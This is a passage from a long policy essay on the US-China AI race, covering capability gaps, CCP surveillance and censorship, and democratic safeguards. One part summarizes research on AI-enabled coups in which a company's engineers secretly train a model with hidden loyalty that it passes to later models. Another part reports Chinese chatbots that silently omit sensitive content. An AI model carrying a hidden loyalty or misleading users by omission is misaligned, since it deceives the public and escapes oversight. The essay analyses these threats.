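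These measurements may understate the American lead. CAISI compares only publicly released models, and a company whose AI is speeding up its own research might hold its best model back. A few months can also make a large difference. CAISI estimates that the odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 than for China's DeepSeek V4. The nine-month gap that Ahmed describes as possible would be a little longer than CAISI's figure, but chip controls and the crackdown on distillation would explain it without any compounding.

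Critics doubt that the process can run very far. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Lawfare, 2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, whereas most technologies run into diminishing returns. Developers have had to multiply their computing power repeatedly to get roughly equal improvements. Arbel and Tokson expect the final limits to be hardware, industry and electricity, where China may be ahead. Wang reports that China's generating capacity was a third of America's in 2000 and more than two and a half times America's by 2024.

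Arbel and Tokson published in May and Drexel at the end of June, all before the summer's acceleration. Drexel wrote that even many optimistic researchers were becoming skeptical of an AI takeoff. Amodei's report weakens their doubts about whether AI can speed up its own development, but it doesn't address the point about electricity and factories, because faster researchers would still have to wait for power plants to be built.

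### How rivals catch up

Arbel and Tokson mainly argue that AI knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The company disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked and where to put their effort. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Knowledge also spreads when researchers publish papers or change jobs, when spies steal it, and when developers distill each other's models by training on their outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

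Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson themselves give two counterexamples, stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical skills that nobody can learn from a paper. America's AI lead is partly of this kind, because its chips are much harder to copy than its methods and models, which leak. Arbel and Tokson reply that o1 shifted competition towards clever methods, where Chinese developers could compete. But a company that kept its best model to itself would at least stop rivals from distilling it, and the November crackdown suggests that American companies have begun to take leaks more seriously.

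How far China has caught up depends on the test. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broad comparison of text models, and that it cost 40% less. But Kimi K3 did far worse than the best American models in the simulated network attack described earlier. DeepSeek V4 appeared about two months behind on tests that DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are secret. Chinese developers seem to have come closest on the tasks that ordinary customers pay for, and a comparison of military power should give more weight to other tasks.

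A lead in models is also worth little until somebody uses it. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and the United States, writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work. He cites reports that American forces planned recent operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. If those reports are right, the planners' model was no newer than those already available in China, despite an eight-month American lead in the laboratory. China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, and Wang thinks its factories could use AI to make more drones and munitions while American firms use it to produce more slide presentations and lawsuits.

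Anthropic expects new AI abilities to reach the battlefield in weeks. AI could shorten the delay by doing the testing and paperwork, but generals would still have to decide how far to trust it. For now, the delay between inventing a model and using it in the military seems to be longer than the gap between American and Chinese models.

### What parity would look like

The Foreign Affairs article predicts an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States and China lead in different parts of AI. American companies would provide the most advanced services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, similarly count at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security organizations and another to bring it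 into the economy, and a country could win some of them while losing others.

This would be parity in power between two countries with different strengths, even if their models were not equally good. It could last for a long time, and the comparative-risk reply would not apply because there would be no dominant state to judge.

Wang accepts that AI will be important but doubts that it will give anyone a decisive advantage, an idea he traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If Americans build superintelligence, he expects Chinese developers to follow closely. Unless the advantage is decisive at once, America may then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, and it did not let the United States dictate to the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948, a year before testing its own bomb.

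In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen writes that coming second mattered less in the Cold War, but that the Second World War would surely have turned out differently if Nazi Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. Even a short monopoly can be decisive if its holder is at war and willing to use the weapon.

Arbel and Tokson argue that, without a finish line, a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They also doubt that AI could disarm China, since many of its nuclear systems are not connected to networks that a hacker could reach. If American leaders do intend a permanent victory, Arbel and Tokson want them to admit what it would involve.

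A defender can answer that a rival might do such things with a temporary lead, even if the United States never would. Parity may also exist only because both countries work to keep up. If one stopped trying, the other's lead could grow until it was decisive. This is a good reason for the United States to stay close to the frontier, but a weaker reason to seek a lead from which China could never recover.

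### When believing in a race creates one

Arbel and Tokson argue that a race can begin because people believe in it. Each government treats the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response, which seems to confirm the other's fears. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like threats to another.

Grace Werner's Palladium essay *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) applies the idea to the speeches of American AI executives. The executives were trying to persuade Washington, but Chinese leaders were listening too. If those leaders came to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be subjugated forever, they would have good reason to spend whatever it took to catch up. If they thought they couldn't catch up, they might move against Taiwan, as FP Analytics also warned.

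Werner connects American chip controls with China's efforts to build its own chip industry, including a $47.5 billion state investment fund announced in May 2024. The controls probably added to those efforts, but the fund was China's third round of such investment in a decade, and the first two began before the broad controls of October 2022. So Beijing had its own reasons to compete, and American talk of a race can't fully explain its efforts.

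Some of that talk is self-serving. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But some people who warn of a race sincerely believe in it, according to the same article.

The obvious reply is that a race is real once a rival is running it, whoever started it. If a false rumor starts a bank run, a depositor who knows the rumor is false may still lose her money by leaving it in the bank. Werner agrees that companies would be right to sound the alarm in one situation, when Beijing is fully committed and Washington is lagging behind. In 2024 she judged that this was not the situation, since China was about a year behind. The gap is smaller now, but the United States is hardly neglecting AI.

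A bank run usually ends when a guarantee makes it safe for people to leave their money in the bank. If two governments are racing out of fear, a similar guarantee, such as an agreement that each could check, might end the race. It would not satisfy a government that wants to dominate. How easily a race can end therefore depends on why each side is racing, and neither government can learn the other's motive from its spending alone.

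### What to look for before granting each claim

The building claim depends partly on how much computing power a dangerous system needs and how quickly that amount falls. If such a system needs a huge data center, a few governments could hold it back for years. If a university could train one, they probably could not, and the claim would be close to certain. The claim also depends on whether developers can keep earning money all the way to the dangerous stage, because restraint has worked best where they could not.

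Official statements about cooperation are poor evidence that a rival would hold back. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and secretly kept developing them. A better test is how the United States and China each act when the other holds back. If the United States pauses, for example, it matters whether Chinese companies slow their largest training runs or the government uses the pause to catch up. Chinese leaders who take seriously the risk that AI will escape human control might stop if Washington did, but those who think the risk is tiny have little reason of their own to stop.

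Testing the single-leader claim requires a record of the gap between the leader and its rival, measured in months over several generations of models, on tests that the developers did not choose. The record should include unreleased models if governments can get access to them. A reader can then compare the gap with how long the leader takes to put a new model to use in its armed forces and industry. The claim becomes plausible if the gap is growing and the leader can act before its rival catches up. On the public evidence from mid-2026, the gap was steady or shrinking, and the American military could take longer to approve a model than China took to match it.

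## Predicting how the Chinese Communist Party would use a decisive advantage

If the CCP gained a decisive advantage, it would be in a position no government has ever held, so a forecast of what it would do can't rely on direct precedent. Writers on the subject use one of four starting points, often without saying which.

Many forecasters expect the party to do more of what it does now. This keeps the forecast close to the facts, but the party now acts under limits that a decisive advantage could loosen, including limited money and staff and the American military nearby. Others rely on stated doctrine, since the party publishes its plans and officials' careers depend on carrying them out. But official phrases can be vague. Zeng, Xiao and Breslin found that Chinese scholars hold diverse views of what is covered by "core interests", Beijing's term for the matters on which it will not compromise.

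Another approach is to assume that the party wants above all to stay in power. Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* supports this assumption. In 2020 Beijing stopped the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group after its founder, Jack Ma, made remarks that China's leader, Xi Jinping, found too dismissive. The wider crackdown wiped $1.1 trillion off the value of China's technology companies. A government that accepts such losses to keep control would be unlikely to leave superintelligence in private hands. But the assumption doesn't help much in predicting foreign policy, because a leader can defend either caution or conquest as a way to keep the party safe.

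The last approach is to consider what would change if the CCP no longer needed millions of people to rule China. This is the most speculative approach, since no government has ever ruled without relying on large numbers of people, but the worst fears about a CCP lead come from it. The four approaches mostly point towards tighter control at home, but they lead to quite different predictions about what the party would do abroad.

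### Why rulers need other people

In May 1989 the party's leaders ordered the army to clear protesters out of Beijing. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead his troops into the city. The party jailed him and found officers who would obey, and in early June soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Xu's refusal shows that even this party cannot take obedience for granted.

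Rulers depend on people like Xu at every level, including clerks who read the mail, police who decide who looks suspicious, judges who pass sentence and soldiers who fire. These people limit what a ruler can do. They cost money, so he has to choose whom to watch. They use their own judgment, so a policeman may let a neighbor's joke pass, and a local official may hide bad news. Some refuse the worst orders. And because soldiers and police can turn on a ruler, he has to keep their commanders content.

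AI could weaken these limits in steps:

1. Software reads messages and recognizes faces, so the state can watch everyone instead of a chosen few.
2. Software also rates how dangerous each person is, and it has no neighbors to protect.
3. The system compares what each official did with what it advised, which makes it harder for officials to be lenient or to lie to their superiors.
4. Armed drones and robots take over from soldiers and police, and nobody is left to refuse an order.

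Aschenbrenner and Amodei worry most about the use of force, as the first section described. Anthropic extends the same worry to surveillance. If AI did most of the work in an economy, workers would also lose influence, because a general strike would no longer frighten the government.

The party would still depend on engineers to keep the data centers running, and they could refuse orders as Xu did. But a few thousand engineers are much easier to select, pay and watch than several million soldiers and police. The same steps would work for any government. They matter more in China because the party also controls the courts, the press and the legislature, so the reluctance of enforcers is one of the few limits left on its power.

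### How many of these steps China has taken

China's most intensive surveillance is in Xinjiang, the home of most of the country's 12 million Uyghurs. The United Nations and human rights groups have condemned arbitrary detention, torture and forced assimilation there. The authorities covered the region with facial-recognition cameras, made residents install surveillance apps on their phones, and built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that flags people as suspicious. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) write in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that early versions wrongly marked some people as high risk, and that police had orders to follow the system without question. The officers who made the arrests therefore lost much of their say in whom to arrest.

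Xinjiang also shows how much labor this kind of repression has needed so far. Besides hiring police, Beijing sent more than a million officials to stay regularly with Uyghur and other Muslim families, where they could observe them at home. It could not do that to 1.4 billion people, but AI might let it get a similar result with far fewer officials.

Some of the methods have already spread. When people protested against Covid lockdowns in 2022, police traced some who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer, and warned them at home. A town in Shanghai's Pudong district asked its supplier for software that would raise an alarm when crowds gathered. The alarms can go to the district's "City Brain", a control center that had access to at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. In Hangzhou, according to a police newspaper, a similar system recognized a fugitive on the street and officers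 arrested him within 17 minutes.

Censorship depends more on human judgment. Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of the online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds, but it still misses satire and coded language. They examined 100 job advertisements for content reviewers from 2025. Employers wanted "political acumen" and most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan (about $420 to $840) a month. Many of the jobs also involved reporting the software's mistakes so that engineers could correct them, so the reviewers are helping to improve software that could replace them. The software is weakest in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages because companies see little profit in them, so the state is funding models for those languages.

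A Chinese national standard requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden topics, and a test set built for the standard classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. The ASPI team showed 200 images, most of them politically sensitive, to four Chinese models and two American ones. Alibaba's Qwen censored the most. It sometimes refused even when an American company hosted it, so at least part of the censorship is in the model itself. Google's Gemini was the most open, while ChatGPT showed mild signs of moderation. The Chinese models often answered but left out the sensitive part, and a user who doesn't already know about it has no way to notice the omission. Ryan calls this "informational gaslighting" in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

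The clearest case of software supervising officials comes from Shanghai's prosecutors. If a prosecutor wants to drop a case when the system recommends prosecution, or prefers probation when it recommends prison, they have to explain why and send a form to a superior for approval. Defense lawyers can't examine the software. Chinese courts were already a weak check, with only 418 acquittals in 2024 and a conviction rate of 99.7%. Prosecutors could still show mercy, but the system makes that harder.

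There is much less evidence that machines are taking over the use of force. Police in the city of Jiujiang reported in 2024 that they had deployed more than 560 drones, but these were for patrols and investigations. The party may also hesitate to arm AI that it fears it could not control.

These findings call for some caution. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, paid for the ASPI report. Much of the evidence comes from state media, purchasing documents and company claims, and Ryan and colleagues warn that local officials and their suppliers have reasons to exaggerate. They also conclude that AI in the justice system has made old threats worse but has not clearly created new ones. Still, a purchasing document is good evidence of what officials want, even if the product doesn't work yet, and a forecast of how officials would use better AI depends on what they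 want.

Official doctrine supports the same prediction. The government's August 2025 "AI+" plan calls for using AI throughout the economy and in governing society, with the party leading at every stage. European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* reports that the Politburo, the party's top leaders, held a study session on controlling the internet that November and embraced AI as a tool for it.

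### Does the technology prevent protest?

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) offer the best evidence on whether police AI works. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI.

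Local authorities bought more police AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district about the size of a large county) rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases of AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the AI's effects hard to measure, because places with more police AI also tend to have more unrest, and a simple comparison could suggest that AI causes protests.

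Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. Protests are more likely in some weather than in others, and the police can't affect the weather. If AI deters protest, good protest weather should bring out fewer extra protests where the police have more AI. As predicted, an increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and police AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect, which counts against the idea that well-run places just have both more AI and fewer protests.

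The study also provides direct evidence about the need for enforcers. A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. The AI seems to have replaced some patrols, though it created work for people who could interpret its output.

Repression helped the AI industry too. Companies that won police contracts in places with recent unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including products for ordinary businesses. Beraja and colleagues therefore think autocracy and AI can strengthen each other, which weakens the old hope that repressive governments will fall behind in technology.

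A quarter is a substantial effect, but far from the end of dissent. The researchers did not randomly assign AI to prefectures, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the result. In the simplest version of the analysis, the effect is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards. The method also provides little evidence about people who would protest in any weather, and they may be the most determined. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI. But they studied facial recognition from the 2010s, before software could read and summarize a whole city's messages.

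### Would a secure party relax?

There is a serious argument that a decisive advantage would make the party less repressive. Governments repress people largely out of fear, and a party that nobody could overthrow would have less to fear from critics. It could let people complain, publish and perhaps even march, and step in only against violence. It could stop punishing whole regions for what a few people might do. The party also loosened its hold on the economy and private life after 1978, under Deng Xiaoping and his allies.

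The party might even find criticism useful. Beraja and colleagues mention a theory that Beijing tolerates some news of local unrest because it reveals what local officials are hiding. But better surveillance would weaken this reason, since the party could then learn about the officials' failings without allowing protests.

The party also has motives for repression other than fear. In Xinjiang and Tibet it is trying to assimilate ethnic minorities, and has cut back or ended schooling in their own languages. It could do this more easily if it were more secure. Some companies also profit from repression. Tencent and Baidu sell censorship tools to smaller companies, and more than 3,000 firms recruit or supply censors. These companies would lose money if the party relaxed censorship, and security officials are rarely promoted for reporting that there are no threats.

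Popularity has not led the party to loosen its control so far. Third Way cites a 2022 survey by the consulting firm Edelman in which 91% of Chinese respondents said they trusted their government. People in a police state may not answer such a question frankly, but if the figure is even roughly right, the party tightened its surveillance even though it had little to fear from most of its citizens.

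Governments usually repress more when repression becomes easier, unless they see less need for it. The most likely outcome seems to be more complete control with fewer visible punishments, because a state rarely needs to arrest people who know it sees everything. Private life might become freer than it is now, but only as long as the party allowed it.

### One ruler and his successor

How the party would use a decisive advantage depends much on who leads it. Xi has concentrated power in his own hands, and he had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018. Other party leaders can still restrain him to some extent because he needs their cooperation and they have their own followers in the army and police. If AI systems that only he controlled replaced those followers, the other leaders, like everyone else, would lose their ability to restrain him.

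Any long-range forecast of the party's conduct is less certain because that conduct has changed so much from one leader to the next. Mao's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, while Deng, from the same party, presided over the start of the fastest reduction in poverty in history. A forecast for the 1980s based on Mao's conduct would have been badly wrong. An all-powerful successor to Xi could be much better or much worse than him, and no one could remove a bad one.

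Mao's death shows how enforcers can affect a succession. He died in September 1976, and within a month Hua Guofeng, the successor he had picked, had Mao's wife and three other radical leaders arrested. Hua could do this because the defense minister and the head of Mao's bodyguard sided with him. The arrests cleared the way for Deng's reforms. If the guards had been AI systems that obeyed only the radicals, China might have stayed on Mao's course for much longer. A succession could also become more dangerous if it were unclear whom the AI should obey, since whoever gained control of it first would take full power.

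### Surveillance for export

The party could do most of this at home without a decisive advantage. It already rules China, and models several months behind the best would be good enough to read people's messages. Repression in Xinjiang could continue under an American lead too, so it is weaker evidence about the difference a Chinese lead would make than people often assume. Dominance would change more for people outside China than for those inside it. At home, it would mainly remove outside pressure, since other countries could no longer impose sanctions or shelter exiles against Beijing's wishes.

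China exports more AI surveillance technology than any other country, according to Ryan and colleagues. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies. They also found that a company became about three times as likely to start exporting after it won a police contract in a place with recent unrest. Selling tools for repression at home thus helps these companies supply governments abroad. Anthropic writes that these exports have already helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent.

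However, sales records don't show how buyers used the products. They also don't show a plan to spread dictatorship, since companies sell to whoever pays. The trade database that Beraja and colleagues used also includes German equipment sold to China and Israeli technology sold to the Brazilian police.

If China were dominant, its AI exports could give it more influence over foreign rulers. An autocrat who ran his police and army on Chinese AI would need fewer loyal officers, but he would depend on Beijing, which could switch the system off. The CCP could then keep friendly rulers in power, or threaten to abandon them, without sending soldiers.

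Beijing is also exploring its own ways to monitor speech abroad. A state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing language models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean to track public opinion. The laboratory says its monitoring platform is useful both in China's minority regions and in countries along the Belt and Road, China's program of trade and infrastructure projects abroad. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, so the software could be used to monitor what people say after they leave China. The evidence so far shows what the laboratory is trying to build, but not that such a system is in use in other countries.

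### The dispute over China's aims

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that Beijing has a long-term plan to displace the United States as world leader. On his reading of party documents, Beijing first tried to blunt American power in Asia. After the 2008 financial crisis it began to build its own regional order, and from about 2016 it extended the effort to the rest of the world. Each change came when Chinese leaders thought the balance of power had shifted in their favor. If Doshi is right, they would expand their aims again were American power to disappear.

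*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that China's government worries mostly about stability at home. Abroad, it finds, the government cares about its borders, its trade, and its claims to places such as Taiwan. The paper draws on a computer-assisted analysis of 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, and a close reading of phrases such as "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". These concerns go back to the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, and Kang and colleagues say they have not grown as China's economy went from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023.

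*What Does China Want?*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, defends using a government's own newspapers to learn its intentions. It argues that Beijing teaches its peaceful message in schools and repeats it on the evening news, so breaking with it later would be politically damaging. It also fairly objects that Western analysts apply a double standard, believing Chinese leaders when they sound threatening and dismissing them when they sound peaceful. But one of the newsletter's readers pointed out that rising powers have rarely announced that they wanted hegemony. They usually said they were protecting trade or recovering lost land, so official language might look much the same whatever Beijing intends. A party that could use AI to control what people read would also find it easier to change its message.

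In *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants*, an exchange of letters about the article, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) question its method and conclusion. Ghiselli and his co-author Todd Hall note that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it attacks Washington. Another argument in the letters is that even if China's goals have stayed the same, its clashes with neighbors show that it has acted more often and taken more risks as it has grown stronger. However, in *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"*, Gruffydd-Jones (2026) calls the article a much-needed challenge to the consensus.

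Other scholars fall somewhere in between. Kuo (2025) summarizes several of their views in *What Does China Want?*, an episode of his China podcast. Jessica Chen Weiss thinks Beijing wants a world that is safe for its own autocracy but doesn't necessarily want to create new autocracies. Ali Wyne worked on a RAND study that called China selectively revisionist, meaning it wants to change some international rules and keep others. Da Wei of Tsinghua University in Beijing says China has neither a strong desire to replace the United States nor the ability to do so. A decisive advantage would give China the ability, so only its lack of a strong desire would hold it back.

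Kang and colleagues show, at most, that China's stated aims stayed limited while it grew from a weak country into a strong one. The main difficulty with using their work here is that the United States was stronger throughout those years, and in 2023 it spent $810 billion on defense against almost $300 billion for China. We can't tell from this record whether Beijing doesn't want more or has lacked the power to pursue it. People often wrongly assume that aims will stay fixed when power grows. The East India Company went to India to trade, and ended up governing much of the country once it had the armies to do so. But aims don't always grow with power, so a critic of Kang and colleagues needs evidence about China in particular. The evidence of greater risk-taking supports a forecast of a pushier China more than one of a China that wants to rule the world.

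### Taiwan, the neighbors and distant countries

There is little disagreement about Taiwan. Kang and colleagues count it among China's lasting concerns, and Pekingnology calls it the one case in which Beijing reserves the option of force. Both accounts imply that even if China's aims are limited, Taiwan's 23 million people would probably lose their self-government without American power in the way. This might happen without a war, because Taiwan's government might surrender if it knew it would lose. Hong Kong gives some idea of what would follow. Beijing promised the city a high degree of autonomy for 50 years from 1997, but in 2020 it imposed a national security law under which the authorities have jailed opposition politicians.

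The disagreement matters more for China's neighbors. Kang and colleagues see no evidence that Beijing wants to conquer countries it does not already claim. On their account, a dominant China would probably settle its disputes in the East and South China Seas and on the Indian border in its own favor, then go on trading. The Philippines and Vietnam would lose some islands and fishing grounds. Elbridge Colby, an undersecretary of defense in Trump's second term, expects worse, and has written that after subjugating Taiwan, China might turn to the Philippines and perhaps Vietnam. Doshi's account suggests an outcome between these two, in which neighbors keep their own governments but give up their alliances with Washington and defer to Beijing on security. China's greater risk-taking makes this more plausible than the mildest forecast, because China already clashes with its neighbors while America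 protects some of them, and would have less reason to hold back once that protection was gone.

Neither Doshi nor Kang and colleagues give a reason to expect Chinese troops in Brazil or Nigeria. If Kang and colleagues are right, distant countries would deal with a powerful trading partner that cared little how they governed themselves. They might still get poor terms. Ryan and colleagues report, for example, that Chinese fishing fleets have begun to use AI to find fish in waters such as those of Mauritania and Vanuatu, where local boats cannot compete. If Doshi is right, Beijing would also write rules for trade, technology and international institutions that other countries would have to accept. If Weiss is right, Beijing would care most about threats to the party's rule at home, including exiles, foreign broadcasters and governments that criticized the party.

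The CCP's repression in Xinjiang does not show that it would conquer the world if it could, though many people infer this. *We want to know what China wants*, published on the Australian commentary site Pearls and Irritations, criticizes the habit of treating authoritarian rule and a growing military as proof of hostile intent. History supports the criticism. Enver Hoxha's Albania was among the most repressive states in Europe and invaded nobody, while Victorian Britain had a parliament and a free press at home and conquered a large part of the world. A party that represses people to stay in power may see foreign conquest as a needless risk.

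Repression at home is a better guide to how the party would treat people under its control and critics within its reach. That repression gives the Taiwanese good reason to fear the party's police. A newspaper in São Paulo would have less to fear, but if it published an exile's account of Xinjiang, Beijing might press Brazil's government to silence it, and Brazil would have no ally stronger than China to turn to.

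## Putting the same question to the United States

No government has ever held a decisive advantage, but the United States has come closer than any other. From 1945 to 1949 it alone had atomic bombs, and for more than a decade after the Soviet Union fell in 1991 no rival came near it in conventional military power. Its conduct in those years gives some evidence of how it acts when it has a large lead. There is no such evidence about China, which has never been in a similar position.

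The evidence is mixed. After 1945 Washington helped rebuild Japan and Western Europe. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but it meant to keep its own bombs until inspections were working, and Moscow rejected the plan. Within a few years it also helped overthrow governments in Iran and Guatemala. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. Rich allies generally did well under American power, while some weaker countries did very badly. G. John Ikenberry, a leading scholar of hegemony, argues that the allies accepted American leadership because Washington tied itself to institutions that limited its use of power. But Washington needed those allies against the Soviet Union, and a country with a decisive advantage might not need any.

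### What the four methods predict

Anyone who expects Washington to do more of what it does now will worry most about weak countries whose governments displease it. On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Doing the same to the leader of a nuclear power would risk a catastrophe, but a decisive advantage would make many more governments as vulnerable as Venezuela's was.

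Official doctrine is harder to interpret. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 quotes Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which could mean anything from selling the best chips to dictating terms to other countries. Some private advocates of a lead are more specific. Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. American doctrine also tends to change sooner than the CCP's, because a new president can discard it.

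Presidents want to keep power as much as party leaders do, but they and their parties have to win elections. This gives them a reason to treat Americans well and much less reason to care about foreigners, who can't vote. Voters have restrained American wars mainly when Americans were dying in them, as 58,000 did in Vietnam. If machines did the fighting, a president could wage a war that killed a great many people abroad without losing much support at home. A president who wants to stay in power is therefore likely to govern fairly moderately at home, as long as elections stay fair, but to act with less restraint abroad.

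The fourth method is to ask what would change if a government needed fewer people to cooperate. American officials have also refused orders, as General Xu did. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but the public outcry helped force Nixon out ten months later. If a president could give more of the government's work to AI, fewer officials would be in a position to refuse.

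### Elections, courts and the record of correcting mistakes

The case for the United States rests largely on what happens after a leader does something wrong. Tomás B.'s *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025), a LessWrong forum post, drew a long debate on this. In one of the first replies, Erich Grunewald argued that the world would be more likely to hear about reckless decisions and near-disasters in an American AI project than in a Chinese one, because China censors its press. He added that voters, judges, journalists and nonprofits could push an American project toward responsible choices, or stop someone who tried to use early AGI to seize power.

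Federalism helps too, because states run American elections and the president does not control the count. In January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, a fellow Republican, to "find" enough votes to overturn his defeat there. The official refused, and Trump had no power to fire him.

The country has also corrected some serious abuses. In the 1970s journalists and a Senate committee exposed illegal spying on Americans by the FBI and the CIA, and in 1978 Congress required the government to get approval from a special court for most national-security wiretaps at home. Other corrections took much longer. During the Second World War the government interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens. The Supreme Court upheld the policy of removing them from the West Coast in 1944, and Congress did not apologize and pay the survivors until 1988.

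A correction that takes 44 years is a poor safeguard against a technology that might make one group's power permanent. The people who won these corrections could also vote in American elections or influence people who could, whereas Iraqis had to wait for American opinion to turn against the war. Still, a slow way of removing bad leaders and reversing bad policies is much better than waiting for a ruler to die, as China did with Mao.

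### What the democracy indices measure

Two well-known indices suggest that these protections have weakened, though they differ on how much. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks country experts, typically five or more per question, to score dozens of features of each political system, and combines their scores into indices from 0 to 1. Its Liberal Democracy index covers courts, civil liberties and limits on the executive as well as elections. The United States fell on that index from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and now ranks 51st of 179 countries.

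No other country's score fell even half as far that year. Only 36 of the more than 25,000 yearly scores recorded since 1789 show a larger drop from the year before. V-Dem puts the American score for 2025 between 0.51 and 0.62, and even the top of that range would mean a steep fall. The biggest declines were in checks on the executive, the rule of law, and freedom of expression.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still classifies it as Free. Freedom House is an American organization that promotes democracy. Its analysts score each country from research, local contacts and news reports, and agree on the result with outside advisers and staff. According to Freedom House, no country rated Free declined more sharply in 2025, but the American score fell by less than 4%, while V-Dem's fell by 24%. Part of the difference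 is that V-Dem's index gives more weight to limits on the executive, where its experts saw the most damage. Those limits also matter most in judging what a president might do with powerful AI.

Both methods depend on human judgment. Using several experts protects against one person's eccentric views, but much less against a political leaning that most of them share. Still, both indexes rate China far below the United States. In recent years China has scored about 9 on Freedom House's scale and below 0.1 on V-Dem's.

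The American score on V-Dem's index has partly recovered from a decline before. Figures that Pew Research Center collected show it falling from 0.83 in 2016 to 0.73 in 2020, then rising to 0.79 by 2023. The latest decline started from a lower level than the earlier one and went much further. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes American elections as largely unaffected "for now", partly because V-Dem scores elections only in years when a country holds them. Staffan Lindberg of V-Dem called the November 2026 midterm elections a critical test, and the next set of scores will cover them.

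### How a president or a company could take power

The indices measure the ordinary erosion of democracy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe how AI might let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. They identify three ways AI could let plotters do without the many helpers they used to need.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. A company's leaders, or a few of its engineers, could secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons while everyone else had older tools. To counter these dangers, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest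 that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the best systems.

Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this, and the United States has more obstacles to one than China does, including rival AI companies and 50 state governments. But if one American project were far enough ahead to overpower China, it might also be far enough ahead to overpower Congress, the courts and the states. A commenter in the LessWrong debate similarly wrote that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Whether a larger lead over China makes Americans safer or puts them in more danger therefore depends on whether several institutions share control of it or a single office or company holds it.

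### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute that began in late 2025 tested some of these protections. The Pentagon had been using Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It now wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

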